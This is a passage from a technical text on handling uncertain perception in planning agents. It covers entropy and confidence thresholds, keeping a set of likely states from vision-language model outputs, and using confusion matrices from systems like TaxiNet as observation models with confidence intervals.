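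The comparison of uncertainty scores used noisy images and a threshold of 0.1 for each score. The score based on the highest probability did markedly worse than entropy and Monte Carlo dropout in Intersection, and slightly better in FlowerGrid. Part of this difference may come from the threshold, which is much stricter for entropy. With two classes, a threshold of 0.1 bits on entropy accepts only images with a highest probability of at least about 0.987, while a threshold of 0.1 on the other score accepts any image with a highest probability of at least 0.90. Being stricter helped in Intersection and hurt in FlowerGrid, which matches these results. A fairer test would set each threshold so that every score rejects the same share of images.

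Two features of the set-up made these tests easier than real driving. The planner trained on images with the same kind and amount of corruption as the test images, so the policy could account for it. In Intersection and FlowerGrid, the agent saw a new random photograph at every step, so one bad image did not make the next one more likely to be bad.

### Keeping a set of likely states

A full belief becomes impractical when the state consists of many separate facts. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are over a billion possible states. In *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, Azran and Keren (2026) describe a compromise between a full belief and a single best guess. Their agent keeps the smallest set of valid states whose total probability reaches a chosen level θ.

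The probabilities come from a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. The agent asks the model about each fact, such as whether the top shelf is clear, and compares its probabilities for "yes" and "no". It then multiplies the probabilities of the individual facts to get the probability of a state, as if the facts were independent. Finally, it removes states that break the rules of the task, such as those with an object in two places, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

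The search finds the set without listing every state.

1. Start with the state in which every fact has its likelier value.
2. Take the most probable state from the queue. If it is valid, add it to the set.
3. Whether or not it is valid, add to the queue all new states that differ from it in one fact.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the set's total probability reaches θ.

The search finds states in order from most to least probable because moving a fact away from its likelier value never raises the probability. Every state the search has not reached is therefore connected, through a chain of one or more neighbours, to a state already in the queue that is at least as probable.

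Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the milk is on the top shelf, 0.3 that it is on the bottom shelf and 0.9 that the fridge is open. The milk can't be on both shelves, which removes 18% of the probability. With θ = 0.85, the search returns three states, all with the fridge open.

| Position of the milk | Probability before rescaling | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Top shelf | 0.378 | 0.46 |
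| Neither shelf | 0.252 | 0.31 |
| Both shelves (invalid) | 0.162 | 0 |
| Bottom shelf | 0.108 | 0.13 |

The best guess alone has a probability of less than one half, while the set has 0.90.

Azran and Keren tested the method with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) on rendered scenes of stacked blocks, a robot sorting groceries and a simulated household. They first recalibrated the model's probabilities with Platt scaling, which is like temperature scaling but also fits an offset. The table shows the results for θ = 0.9.

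| | Blocks | Groceries | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess is the true state | 79% | 28% | 52% |
| Set contains the true state | 93% | 78% | 86% |
| Average number of states in the set | 4.4 | 27 | 1,039 |

They then used a planner to find the largest set of states such that the same plan reaches the goal from every state in it. Compared with planning from the best guess, this raised the success rate from 16.7% to 32.6% with the blocks and from 70.7% to 80.0% with the groceries. With the blocks, the best guess was right far more often than plans based on it succeeded, which suggests that something other than a wrong guess caused most failures.

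An agent that finds such a plan also has less reason to take a measurement, because it would act the same way in every state in the set. But this holds only if the true state is in the set, and the search guarantees only that the probabilities the model assigns to the states in the set add up to θ. With the groceries, sets to which the model assigned an average probability of 0.91 contained the true state 78% of the time.

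The gap was larger for some smaller models. Azran and Keren describe a large set as a visible sign of poor perception, and one 8-billion-parameter model's typical set for the blocks grew to 171 states. But Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, typically produced about eight states for the same scenes, and its sets contained the true state only 44% of the time. An overconfident model therefore produces a small set that often omits the true state, much as an overconfident classifier produces a sharp belief in the wrong state.

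Multiplying the facts' probabilities can cause the same problem even if each one is calibrated. Suppose two facts each have a 90% chance of being read correctly, but glare always causes both to be misread together. The true chance that both are wrong is 10%, while the product gives 1%. A set with θ = 0.95 would leave out the state where both are wrong and contain the truth only 90% of the time. Conformal prediction could set the threshold from measured states. Azran and Keren leave this kind of calibration and updating the set over time to future work.

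### Counting the classifier's mistakes

Another approach ignores the classifier's probabilities and counts how often the classifier is wrong. The designer runs it on test images whose true states are known and records the results in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true state and one column for each output. *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates a taxiing plane's position and heading from camera images. The test used 11,108 images and gave these results for the heading.

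| True heading | Output: left | Output: straight | Output: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each row by its total gives the probability of each output in each true state. When the plane is heading left, the network outputs "left" with probability 2,010/2,101, or 0.957. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with these probabilities in a model of the whole system, then calculated the probability that the plane would leave the taxiway.

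The same numbers can also be used as the observation model in a belief update, where the observation is the classifier's output. Each row already gives the probabilities of the observations given the state, so the agent doesn't need to divide by a class prior. If all three headings are equally likely beforehand, then after an output of "left" the probability that the plane is going left is 0.957/(0.957 + 0.304 + 0.107), or 0.70. Among the test images, only 46% of the "left" outputs were correct, because most of the test images showed a plane going straight.

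A counted matrix also limits the damage from one bad image. Suppose a traffic light classifier reads 5% of red lights as green and 95% of green lights correctly. An output of "green" then multiplies the odds of green by 19, even if the classifier gives green a probability of 0.999. In the earlier example, the belief in red falls from 0.95 to 0.50 instead of to 0.02.

The error rates are frequencies, so the designer can compute confidence intervals for them. TaxiNet recognised 1,017 of 1,972 right headings, or 51.6%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 54%. With only 20 images, the interval would be about ten times wider. None of the 2,101 left headings produced the output "right", but the true rate could still be about 0.14%. Using the raw zero would let one output of "right" rule out a left heading completely. Adding imaginary counts, as a Dirichlet prior does, avoids this.

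Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated intervals for the safety of the whole system, but they left out transitions they had never observed. They could not get beyond four steps within two hours, whereas a calculation without intervals took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

Intervals around the counts don't cover every error. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out that accuracy can vary within a single row. A detector might notice 99% of obstacles at 10 metres and 81% at 30 metres, so a row for the whole range could show 90%, which is too high for a car that relies on seeing obstacles at 30 metres. Their method widens the intervals by estimating this variation, and they prove that the result is cautious enough with high probability. In tests on a simulated braking system, it never overstated safety, but simpler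 methods did.

### What the average hides

Anyone with a new set of labelled images can check a counted error rate, but not a single output of 0.99. However, the rate depends only on the classifier's label, so a clear photograph and a foggy one get the same weight if the classifier gives them the same label. The counts also apply only to images like those in the test set. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the test images are independent draws from the conditions the plane will meet, and that those conditions don't change. They describe their analysis as average-case, not worst-case.

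One remedy is to use a separate matrix for each set of conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) takes this approach because a single matrix gave overly imprecise results. Choosing the right matrix then requires knowing which conditions apply.

Another remedy reintroduces some of the classifier's own confidence. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, build separate matrices of counts for inputs that pass and fail a check, such as whether the highest probability after temperature scaling is at least 0.8. In one experiment, a robot had to predict whether it was about to collide with another moving object. Of 49,000 test inputs, 28,843 passed the check.

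| True situation | Check | Output: collision | Output: no collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | Passed | 2,302 | 180 |
| Collision course | Failed | 2,786 | 353 |
| No collision course | Passed | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| No collision course | Failed | 8,447 | 8,571 |

The robot can treat the output and the result of the check as one observation. If the prior probability of a collision course is 25%, as in their model of the robot's task, the counts lead to these beliefs.

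| Output | Belief in a collision course, check ignored | Check passed | Check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 57% | 82% | 46% |
| No collision | 3.9% | 1.8% | 9.6% |

A warning that passes the check is therefore much stronger evidence than one that fails it. Calinescu and colleagues proved that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse if the counted rates are correct.

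The method still can't identify an individual image that the model gets confidently wrong, because such an image passes the check. But if the test set includes enough of these images, the measured error rate for the passing group rises, and the agent gives less weight to all confident outputs. For the noisy traffic lights in Intersection, this would improve on taking a confidence of 0.99 at face value, although nobody appears to have tested it there.

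Splitting the counts more finely, for instance into ten ranges of confidence, would capture more of the differences between images but leave fewer test images in each row. With n pass-or-fail checks there are 2ⁿ matrices, so ten checks would spread the 49,000 inputs over 1,024 matrices, an average of about 48 each. Some rows would then contain only one or two images, and their error rates would be as unreliable as the agent's estimate in case B.
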